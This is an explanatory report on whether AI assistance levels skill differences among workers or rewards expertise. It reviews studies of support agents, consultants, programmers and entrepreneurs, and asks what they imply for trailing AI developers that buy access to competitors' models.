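# Whether AI assistance levels skill differences and helps trailing AI developers catch up

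## The question and the three main answers

AI developers now use their own models to do part of their research. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files, run commands and work through many steps on a single instruction, do much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation. A developer with weaker models can often buy access to stronger ones, sometimes a competitor's, but whether this helps it catch up is an open question. Evidence comes partly from studies of how AI assistance affects workers and partly from measurements of AI developers.

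One answer is that AI assistance does help trailing developers catch up, by analogy with office work. Several field studies found that AI assistants raised the output of less skilled workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), for example, found this among customer-support agents. On this view, trailing developers, whose models match those of the leading developers only later, resemble less skilled workers because they do the same job less well. If trailing and leading developers use the same assistant, the trailing ones should gain more, and the gap between them should shrink.

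Legislators and companies already act on guesses about this. In November 2026 The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and itself an AI developer, was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, primarily to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from its models. Microsoft has the right to resell them and does not apply the same restrictions, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). In June, Constantin (2026), in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*, had already put ByteDance on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI models. The US House Select Committee on the CCP objected on the day the news of the talks broke, citing "serious concerns over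 American companies helping China catch up" in its press release *Moolenaar* (2026). Its objection assumes that access to a strong model helps a trailing developer catch up.

Access to stronger models could help a trailing developer catch up in two ways. First, its engineers could use the models as assistants. Microsoft believes that ByteDance uses them mainly for tasks that include software development, as 吕 (2026) reported in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Second, the developer could use the models for distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. OpenAI has complained to Microsoft about distillation by Chinese firms, though The Information did not accuse ByteDance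 of it. A developer could gain a great deal from distillation even if AI assistance did nothing for its researchers. Evidence that distillation works therefore doesn't show that AI assistance helps less skilled people more, and a restriction that stops one use may not affect the other.

The same uncertainty affects decisions about allies. If AI most helps those who are behind, a government could cheaply improve an ally's weaker laboratories by giving them access to a strong model. If it most helps experts, the ally would need experienced researchers first. The uncertainty also affects proposals to slow AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. How much a country risks by slowing its own laboratories depends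 on how quickly trailing ones could catch up with the AI tools they already have.

### Levelling, and two ways to measure it

Skill levelling means that AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, so the gap between them shrinks. Returns to expertise are the opposite pattern, in which AI helps people who already understand the task more than it helps others, so the gap widens.

Both definitions depend on what "more" means, because a gain can be larger in proportion but smaller in absolute terms. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises an experiment in which below-average management consultants improved by 43% with an AI assistant and above-average ones by 17%. If two hypothetical workers who score 4 and 6 on a test of output improved by those percentages, they would score 5.7 and 7.0, and the gap between them would fall from 2 points to 1.3. If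 both improved by 50% instead, they would score 6 and 9. The stronger worker would still score one and a half times as much as the weaker, but the gap would grow to 3 points.

Between these two cases lies one that is easy to misreport. If the weaker worker gains 43% and the stronger 35%, the weaker has the larger percentage gain, and yet the difference in points widens:

| Gain of weaker and stronger worker | Scores afterwards | Difference | Ratio |
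|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 and 6 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 43% and 17% | 5.7 and 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.23 |
| 43% and 35% | 5.7 and 8.1 | 2.4 | 1.42 |
| 50% and 50% | 6 and 9 | 3 | 1.50 |

The ratio of the stronger worker's score to the weaker's falls whenever the weaker worker gains more in percentage terms. The difference between their scores falls only if the weaker worker also gains more points. If the scores start at 4 and 6, the stronger worker's percentage gain must be less than two thirds of the weaker's for the difference to fall. For example, if the weaker worker gains 43%, the stronger must gain less than about 29%.

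The right measure depends on the use. An employer who pays by the piece may care about the ratio. In a race to reach some level of capability first, the remaining distance also matters. People often describe AI's effect on research as a multiple ("twice as productive"). If the multiple is the same for everyone, it does not change the ratio but increases the difference.

### What a frontier laboratory does

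The work of a frontier AI laboratory is harder to describe than that of customer-support agents, who answer queries, and until recently nobody had a detailed list of the tasks involved. The research group Epoch AI drew one up in June 2026, modelled on the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. The database itself was too coarse because one of its tasks for computer researchers, analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks in six phases and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the researchers' own estimates, which they call quite subjective.

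Separating execution from research judgment helps answer the question of who gains from AI help. Execution is carrying out a specified piece of work, such as writing code or running an experiment. Research judgment is deciding what to study, which results to believe, and what to pursue or drop. Epoch AI does not sort its phases this way, and most of them involve both, so the last column below is approximate.

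| Phase | What it covers | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judgment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Judgment |
| Build | Code and datasets | Execution |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Execution |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside | Judgment, with much execution |
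| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Execution |

"Run" is mostly routine operation, but it also takes some judgment. Epoch AI divides it into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service stable for users. Someone who watches a large training run has to decide whether an odd curve is noise or the start of a failure, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes that monitoring as a matter of heuristics and improvised interventions. "Analyze" is more evenly split between execution, such as drawing charts, and judgment, such as deciding whether an apparent improvement is real. A wrong decision there can waste months of work on a method that does not hold up. Epoch AI's researchers tried to divide tasks more finely where they call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for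 refining a trained model, because people disagree about this part of the job.

OpenAI classified the output of its own coding agents by the six phases. Use rose in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The fraction probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, because OpenAI measured the volume of text and a plan is much shorter than the code that follows from it. AI can also do some work that requires judgment. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They also note that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and include little on generating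 or ranking ideas. So most of the evidence on AI in research concerns execution, and little of it covers generating and ranking ideas, where a leading laboratory's experience might matter most.

Besides staff, a laboratory needs computing power, usually called compute, for training runs and experiments. OpenAI names compute as another limit on progress, one that may tighten as other bottlenecks ease.

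Two measures describe how far one developer is behind another. The capability gap is the difference between the two developers' best models on a common scale at one date. The time lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level.

A common measure of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combination of many benchmark results into one score per model. A revision in November 2026 gave it better-grounded uncertainty estimates and made direct comparisons between models possible. Developers tend to describe the gap in months. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If the frontier starts to advance faster, a follower can stay the same number of months behind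 while the gap in points grows.

### Three answers

One view is that AI assistance reduces skill differences. A strong model supplies much of what an inexperienced researcher lacks, including working code, standard methods and quick answers to technical questions. It adds less for an expert, who already has these. On this view, trailing developers would gain the most from access to strong models, and selling them that access would narrow the leaders' advantage.

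Others hold that AI assistance helps experts most. An agent can run ten experiments overnight, but someone has to choose ten worth running and notice when a result is implausibly good. People with that judgment can now apply it to far more work, so on this view the best researchers, and the laboratories that employ them, would pull further ahead.

The third answer is that a laboratory's position depends more on access, timing and resources than on which individuals gain from AI assistance. As the newsletter The Rundown AI observes, developers of frontier models can use them internally before anyone else has them. The richest developers can also run more agents and experiments. A trailing laboratory might therefore fall further behind even if AI assistance helped its weakest staff most.

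Levelling and returns to expertise are rival claims about the same people, though each may hold for different tasks. The claim about access and resources is compatible with either, so someone can accept every result from the customer-support study and still doubt that a trailing laboratory will catch up.

### From office workers to laboratories

To get from office workers to competing AI developers, the inference has to pass through two steps, and it can fail at either.

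For the levelling seen in other work to help trailing AI developers, it must also occur in AI research. A customer-support agent meets many problems that more experienced colleagues have already solved, and a model trained on past conversations can pass on the solutions. Some problems in AI research are similar, such as when a newcomer cannot get an experiment to run on the company's cluster. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for such problems saw attendance fall in 2026. Choosing a research direction is different, because nobody yet knows the answer and the model has no record of an expert who got it right. *AI and jobs* reports that even among the consultants, the narrowing disappeared on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. AI can now do far more tasks than GPT-4, the 2023 model used in that experiment. That may extend levelling to more parts of research, but it could equally shift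 the advantage to whoever is best at the parts AI still cannot do.

For AI assistance to help trailing developers catch up, what holds for individuals must also hold for the laboratories that employ them. This is the weaker step in the argument, because a laboratory may employ excellent researchers and still trail if it started later or has fewer chips. In November 2026, for example, while ByteDance was negotiating for more access to OpenAI's models, banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance was to use. An assistant that made every ByteDance researcher as productive as the best at OpenAI would not supply those chips.

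The comparison with workers also assumes that both sides get the same help. In the customer-support study, novices and experts used the same assistant, and the experts had not built it. But a leading AI developer builds the assistant, uses it first, and decides when and in what form to sell it to trailing developers.

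## The case that AI help raises the least skilled most

If AI supplies what experts already have and weaker workers lack, it should narrow the gap between them. Researchers have found this pattern in customer support, business writing, consulting and programming. Most of their experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gains is out of date, but it is still useful to know who gained most and why.

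### Customer support

The best-known of these studies, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covers 5,179 agents who gave technical support to business customers. Their employer introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents could use or ignore them. The researchers measured how many issues each agent resolved per hour, and compared agents by their earlier performance and time in the job.

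*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reports that with AI help the average agent resolved 15% more issues per hour and novices resolved 30% more. The most skilled agents hardly gained, so the gap between them and novices narrowed both as a ratio and in issues per hour. The quality of the most skilled agents' conversations also fell slightly.

The usual explanation is that the model passes on the practices of the best support agents. A support firm's records contain many chats in which a skilled agent diagnosed the customer's problem and explained the fix. A model trained on those chats learns which questions and answers tend to lead to a solution, and suggests similar replies to any agent handling a similar problem. A new agent who sends the suggested reply does roughly what a skilled colleague would have done, without the months of practice, while the skilled colleague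 learns little from the same suggestion.

Some of the study's other results fit this account. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of generative AI in product management, reports that an analysis of the chats suggested the assistant led less-skilled agents to write more like highly skilled ones. Agents who followed the suggestions more often also improved faster, and the improvement showed even when the assistant was unavailable, so they seem to have learned something from it. But agents chose how often to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them most may simply have been keener to learn.

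If the explanation is right, the model can pass on only what somebody in the records already knew. It can therefore bring other agents closer to the best one, but the best one has little to learn from it.

The firm had introduced its assistant in stages, without choosing agents at random. In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with 5,940 agents who had less than a year in the job. About half of them received an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the agents into fifths by the ratings, on a scale from one to five, that customers had given them in the four weeks before the trial.

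Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest fifth of agents, 0.19 for the second fifth and 0.08 for the middle fifth. Ratings showed no clear change in the fourth fifth and fell by 0.28 points in the top fifth. The weakest agents also used the assistant most, in 39% of their chats compared with 18% for the strongest.

Some of this levelling came from the best agents getting worse. When they used the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that had worked well. The weaker agents' ratings improved, but their customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant could make a weak agent quicker and more pleasant to deal with, but it could not offer customers any new remedy because Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer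 had not changed.

### Writing and consulting

In 2023, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 453 professionals with college degrees. The participants wrote press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, and it worked about 40% faster and received grades about 18% higher. The people who had performed worst at first gained the most, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that initial inequalities between participants halved.

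The narrowing may have had little to do with the transfer of good practice. More than two thirds of the participants with ChatGPT handed in its text unchanged. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and point out that an employer might respond by automating the task. When most people submit drafts by the same model, their grades will converge whether or not anyone has learned to write better. Still, the gap in the quality of the finished text did narrow.

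The consultants described earlier, whose unequal gains illustrated levelling, were part of a larger experiment at Boston Consulting Group. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) recruited 758 of the firm's consultants in 2023 and had each do a first task without AI. They then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One continued without AI, one could use GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and one had GPT-4 plus some instruction in prompting it.

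About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks around the launch of a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well. Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and instruction. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

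The researchers split the consultants who had AI into halves by their score on the first task. The bottom half improved by 43% between the first task and the second, and the top half by 17%. These figures probably overstate how much AI levels skill differences. A single task is a noisy measure of skill, so the bottom half will have included some good consultants who happened to do badly and would probably have done better the next time without any help. This effect, called regression to the mean, may have been large here, because a consultant who scored one point higher than another on the first task scored less than 0.2 points higher on the second, after allowing for who had AI. A cleaner test would compare these gains with those of weak and strong consultants who did both tasks without AI.

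The researchers gave the other half of the consultants a task designed to mislead GPT-4. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. Of those with GPT-4, 70.6% did, and of those given both GPT-4 and instruction, only 60% did. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive.

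An AI assistant can do harm where the model is wrong, because it gives the same well-argued mistake to everyone who trusts it. Newer models get fewer tasks wrong, but the claim that AI help levels skill differences still applies only to work that models already do well.

### Programming

Programming is closer to what AI laboratories do, since much of their work is writing and running code. In 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran an early experiment with programmers, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server as fast as they could. They gave a random 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an assistant that at the time suggested code as the programmer typed.

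Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Peng and colleagues measured skill by years of professional programming, and estimated that each additional year reduced the time saved by about eight minutes. The evidence for this was weak, because the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06) and experience was only one of eight characteristics examined in a sample of 70. The same analysis also showed a larger benefit for people who programmed for more hours a day, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Copilot helped people with less practice the most.

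Later studies of broader groups all found smaller gains than this, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. The most important is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which combines trials at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in all. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and gave it to some developers or teams earlier than others. The study measured output by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review.

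Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The margin of error was wide, from about 6% to 46%, partly because developers' output varies a lot from week to week and partly because Microsoft ended its trial early, as developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too.

Only Microsoft's data allowed a comparison by skill. Cui and colleagues split the company's developers at the median, separately by tenure, job level and earlier output. Newer staff were more likely to adopt Copilot (82%, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff), and the gains appeared to come mainly from recent hires and people in junior roles. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

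The Microsoft study is still useful evidence for the levelling view. In the writing and consulting experiments, everyone did the same exercise, which may have been too easy for the best participants. Microsoft's developers did their normal jobs, in which senior people get harder work, and junior people still seem to have gained more. The result also comes from a skilled and well-paid occupation. The study's main weakness is that it counts pull requests, which miss much of what senior staff contribute. Senior staff write less code and review more of other people's, and the count would not show whether Copilot made them better at design or review.

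### People with different levels of education

Employees of a single company, even the weakest, have all passed the same hiring process. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) looked for levelling across a wider range of people. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Of these, 520 had lower education, meaning they had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of any further course. The other 654 had higher education.

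Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, for example at a cafeteria, and a report with text, a figure and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could consult an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Everyone then immediately answered questions about the same problem without AI. A language model graded the answers, and two economics students who marked a tenth of them by hand gave similar scores.

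The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Zero is the average score of the less-educated participants who worked without AI.

| | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, no AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

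AI helped less-educated people more than more-educated people, reducing the gap between them by about three quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. Less-educated people with AI also did much better than more-educated people without it. Of the studies described so far, this is the clearest evidence of levelling, because the researchers designed it to measure the gap between two groups and had a comparison group for each.

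Much less of the effect remained once the assistant was gone. Less-educated participants who had used AI did slightly better on the later questions than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations. The gap between the education groups was 0.20 among people who had used AI and 0.30 among those who had never had it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The questions also came straight after the task and concerned the same problem, so they did not measure whether anyone had become better at solving new problems.

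Cruces and colleagues explain the result differently from the customer-support study, since their assistant had not learned from the best employees of a particular firm. In their account, less-educated participants had been held back more by a lack of things the assistant could supply, such as experience with abstract reasoning and formal writing. Both groups asked for help with about the same share of the task, but the more educated participants gave more detailed instructions and were less likely to paste in the whole answer, which may be why a gap remained.

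Some participants did keep what they had gained. Among those who asked for a lot of help, people who spent longer than average on the task scored far higher on the later questions than people who rushed, although the two groups scored about the same on the task itself. Participants chose how long to spend, so this doesn't prove that the extra time caused the higher scores, but it fits the common-sense view that people learn from an AI's answer only if they think about it.

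Whether workers learned anything may not matter to an employer as long as the assistant stays available. Learning matters more when access can end, as it can for a company that relies on a competitor's model.

### How a ceiling can look like levelling

A test with a maximum score can show levelling even when AI helps everyone equally. Suppose a weak worker scores 4 out of 10, a strong one scores 8, and AI improves the work of each by 4 points. The weak worker now scores 8. The strong worker's answer is worth 12 but can score only 10. The measured gap has fallen from 4 points to 2, and AI appears to have helped the weak worker twice as much, although the real gap is still 4.

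Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect. With AI, about 13% of the less-educated participants and 21% of the more-educated ones scored in the top category, between 9.75 and 10 out of 10. The test may therefore have hidden some of the more-educated group's gain, but probably not enough to explain why that group gained 0.41 standard deviations less than the other. For the ceiling alone to explain that difference, the 21% at the top would have to have been better than their scores by nearly two standard deviations on average, which is more than twice their whole group's average gain from AI. The required amount would be even larger if the ceiling also hid some of the less-educated group's gain.

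The consultants averaged below 6 out of 10 even with GPT-4, well below the top of the scale. Regression to the mean is a bigger concern for their results.

In customer support the limit is less obvious. An agent's speed has no maximum score, but it depends partly on the customer. In the average Alibaba chat, agents took a total of 171 seconds to reply and customers took 261. An agent who already replies quickly has little time left to save, and an assistant for agents can do little about a customer who types slowly. Some of the levelling in speed may therefore reflect this limit.

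The quality of the model's own answer can act as another kind of ceiling. If the model's draft deserves 8 out of 10 and everybody submits it, everybody gets 8. The test is accurate and the gap really has closed, but only because the model can do nearly the whole task by itself. We can therefore learn little from the result about tasks where the draft is only a starting point. This probably happened a good deal in Noy and Zhang's experiment.

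### Experienced developers who became slower

If the levelling view is right, people who know a job best should gain least from AI. A trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, seemed to confirm this in an extreme form. Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose tasks in code they already knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

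People who think AI levels skill differences cite this trial because it seems to extend the pattern from the support study, where the top agents gained almost nothing. They argue that a developer who knows a project thoroughly has little to learn from an assistant and loses time checking its suggestions.

The trial cannot show whether AI helps less skilled developers more, because it tested only experienced ones. It compared each developer's work on tasks with and without AI. Beginners might have gained a lot on the same projects, or lost even more time because they could not tell which suggestions were wrong.

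The result is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, bringing back 10 of the original developers and recruiting 47 others. The estimates it published in February 2026 suggested that AI saved time. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

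METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people, and it had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once.

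Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it was, and METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. The second trial is no better for comparing skill levels. Its new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer, but they were also experienced, and the median participant had been programming for ten years.

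### The argument applied to laboratories

Someone who accepts that AI levels skill differences among workers can extend the argument to AI developers. Researchers at a trailing laboratory know in general how to build a frontier model but have less experience making one work. They lose weeks to failed training runs, slow code and badly prepared data, problems that researchers at a leading laboratory solved long ago. A strong model has learned from many papers, programs and technical discussions that contain many of the solutions. It can help these researchers as the support assistant helped new agents, while researchers at the leading laboratory learn less from it.

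On this view it doesn't matter much whether the trailing laboratory's staff learn anything, because training code that works is just as useful if an engineer pasted it in. Most people in the writing experiment handed in the model's text, which was a weakness there but is no objection here as long as the laboratory keeps its access to the model. The argument also holds if AI help only narrows the gap. In Argentina a quarter of the gap remained, and a laboratory that closed three quarters of its distance from the leader would have caught up a great deal.

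Defenders can also argue that the programming evidence is relevant to AI development. Microsoft's junior developers appeared to gain more than senior ones in real jobs, and METR describes developer productivity as an important input to faster AI research. If a leading and a trailing laboratory adopt the same model, the trailing one's output should therefore grow by a larger percentage. If the pattern is as strong as in customer support, where the best agents hardly gained, the absolute difference in output should shrink too.

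The argument is less convincing for methods that only the leading laboratory knows. The support assistant could pass on the best agents' habits because it had learned from records of their work. A model sold to competitors can pass on a leading laboratory's unpublished methods only if its developer trained it on them, deliberately or not.

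## The case that AI help rewards those who already know the work

People who think AI rewards expertise argue that as AI makes programs and text easier to produce, the outcome depends more on what the user knows. A beginner also gets more output, but may not be able to tell which parts are good.

If AI help rewards those who already know the work, experts should gain the most from it, unlike in customer support, where novices did. Several studies have found signs of experts gaining more, mostly in work where people had to decide for themselves what to do with the AI's answers.

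### Programmers on GitHub

The largest of these studies, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), examined code that people had written in the ordinary course of their work. It covered more than 30 million changes that 160,097 developers made to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. About 100,000 of the developers were in the United States, and the rest were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

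Programmers rarely label code as AI-written, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise it, using functions (self-contained blocks of code that do one job) written by people and by AI. Most of the human functions came from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. To get the AI functions, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Both sets of code did the same jobs, so the classifier had to learn to tell them apart by how they were written. Given one new function of each kind, it would rank the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's about 96% of the time.

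Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%. Surveys and the Microsoft trial also found more use among newer staff. Daniotti and colleagues did not test why newer developers use AI more, but other researchers have suggested reasons. Experts have settled routines that AI can be hard to fit into, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on business founders. Beginners may also keep using AI because learning to do the work themselves takes more effort.

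If AI helped all its users equally, beginners should have gained most, because they used it most. In an earlier version of their paper, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) expected beginners' heavier use to narrow the productivity gap, other things being equal. When they broke the results down by seniority for the final version, they found the opposite. They compared each American developer's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use, allowing for trends that affected everyone. They measured output in commits, which are saved sets of changes. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall. Senior developers accounted for the whole increase, with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no clear change. Only senior developers began to use more new combinations of software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code.

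Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not test it either.

The figures also need care because the study was not an experiment. A developer who starts a new project may use more AI and make more commits for that reason alone. The researchers checked the years before AI coding tools existed, when anything the classifier flagged was a false alarm, and found that the false alarms did not predict output. Even so, the 2025 version describes the design as "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

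When the classifier mislabels code, any gain in output from AI use looks smaller than it is, especially for people who write little code, because the estimate of their AI use rests on a handful of functions. If early-career developers write less, the study could have missed a real gain among them. The study also counted commits without judging their quality, and its data end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

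### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the block lasted until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block to study how programmers worked without ChatGPT. They compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over the last four working days before the block and the first four after it began.

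The study measured the effect of a block on ChatGPT. Less experienced users did more without it. On an average day, about 23% of them did some productive work on GitHub, and the block raised that share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Experienced users' overall output did not clearly change, but they resolved slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). ChatGPT therefore seems to have held beginners back while helping experienced users a little with routine work, which supports the view that AI rewards expertise.

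Kreitmeir and Raschky think the most likely reason is that beginners were losing time to wrong answers. They cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The study is weak evidence about current AI. Models now make far fewer programming mistakes than ChatGPT did in early 2023, and the effect on beginners was already shrinking after two days. GitHub Copilot remained available throughout, and some Italians bypassed the block. The researchers also had to judge experience by GitHub account age, counting anyone who joined before 2017 as experienced, so a veteran programmer who opened an account in 2018 would have counted as a beginner.

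### Directing a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides evidence on newer tools. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in how useful the tool appears, but few others could study its use on this scale.

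Claude read the transcript of each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating has little to do with job titles, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

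Claude also judged whether users had achieved their goals. The strictest measure, "verified success", also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user saying that it had worked. Anthropic then adjusted the results to compare sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work on the same subject, of similar estimated value, and by users in the same broad occupation group.

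| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts in sessions where the transcript contained clear evidence of trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. This fits the idea that experts are better at getting an agent back on course. Experts also got more work from each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

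Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Above intermediate, the verified success rate differed by at most five percentage points. Anthropic concludes that the gains come mostly from "competence, not mastery".

Everyone in the study had Claude, so the results show who succeeded with it but not how much it helped them. This is the main difficulty with using the study as evidence of returns to expertise. Suppose that, with Claude, experts succeed at 33% of their tasks and novices at 15%. If the rates without Claude would have been 25% for experts and 1% for novices, it has added 8 percentage points for experts and 14 for novices, which is skill levelling. If they would have been 10% for experts and 5% for novices, it has added 23 points for experts and only 10 for novices. The study's results are consistent with both cases.

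Some of its other results look more like levelling. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Few lawyers or managers could have written that code alone, so the difference without Claude would surely have been much larger. Claude may have levelled coding skill while still rewarding knowledge of the problem the code was meant to solve.

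A second difficulty is that Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session goes badly, Claude may correct the user a lot, which makes the user look like a novice. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. Some of the gap in verified success may therefore come from experts leaving more evidence. The gap is much smaller in relative terms (77% against 91–92%) when the measure is at least partial success, which depends less on such evidence.

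### Business advice in Kenya

A randomised trial avoids both problems. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. They gave a randomly chosen half free access over WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

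The researchers combined each owner's reported revenues and profits into one measure of performance. On average, access to the adviser made no detectable difference. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses in the weaker half before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar businesses without it, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

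The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. In the working paper, if the adviser had no effect, a loss that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007), and a gain that large 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The difference between the two groups would also be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). Regression to the mean may have exaggerated the levelling among the consultants, but it cannot explain this result, because the researchers compared weak businesses with other weak businesses and strong ones with other strong ones.

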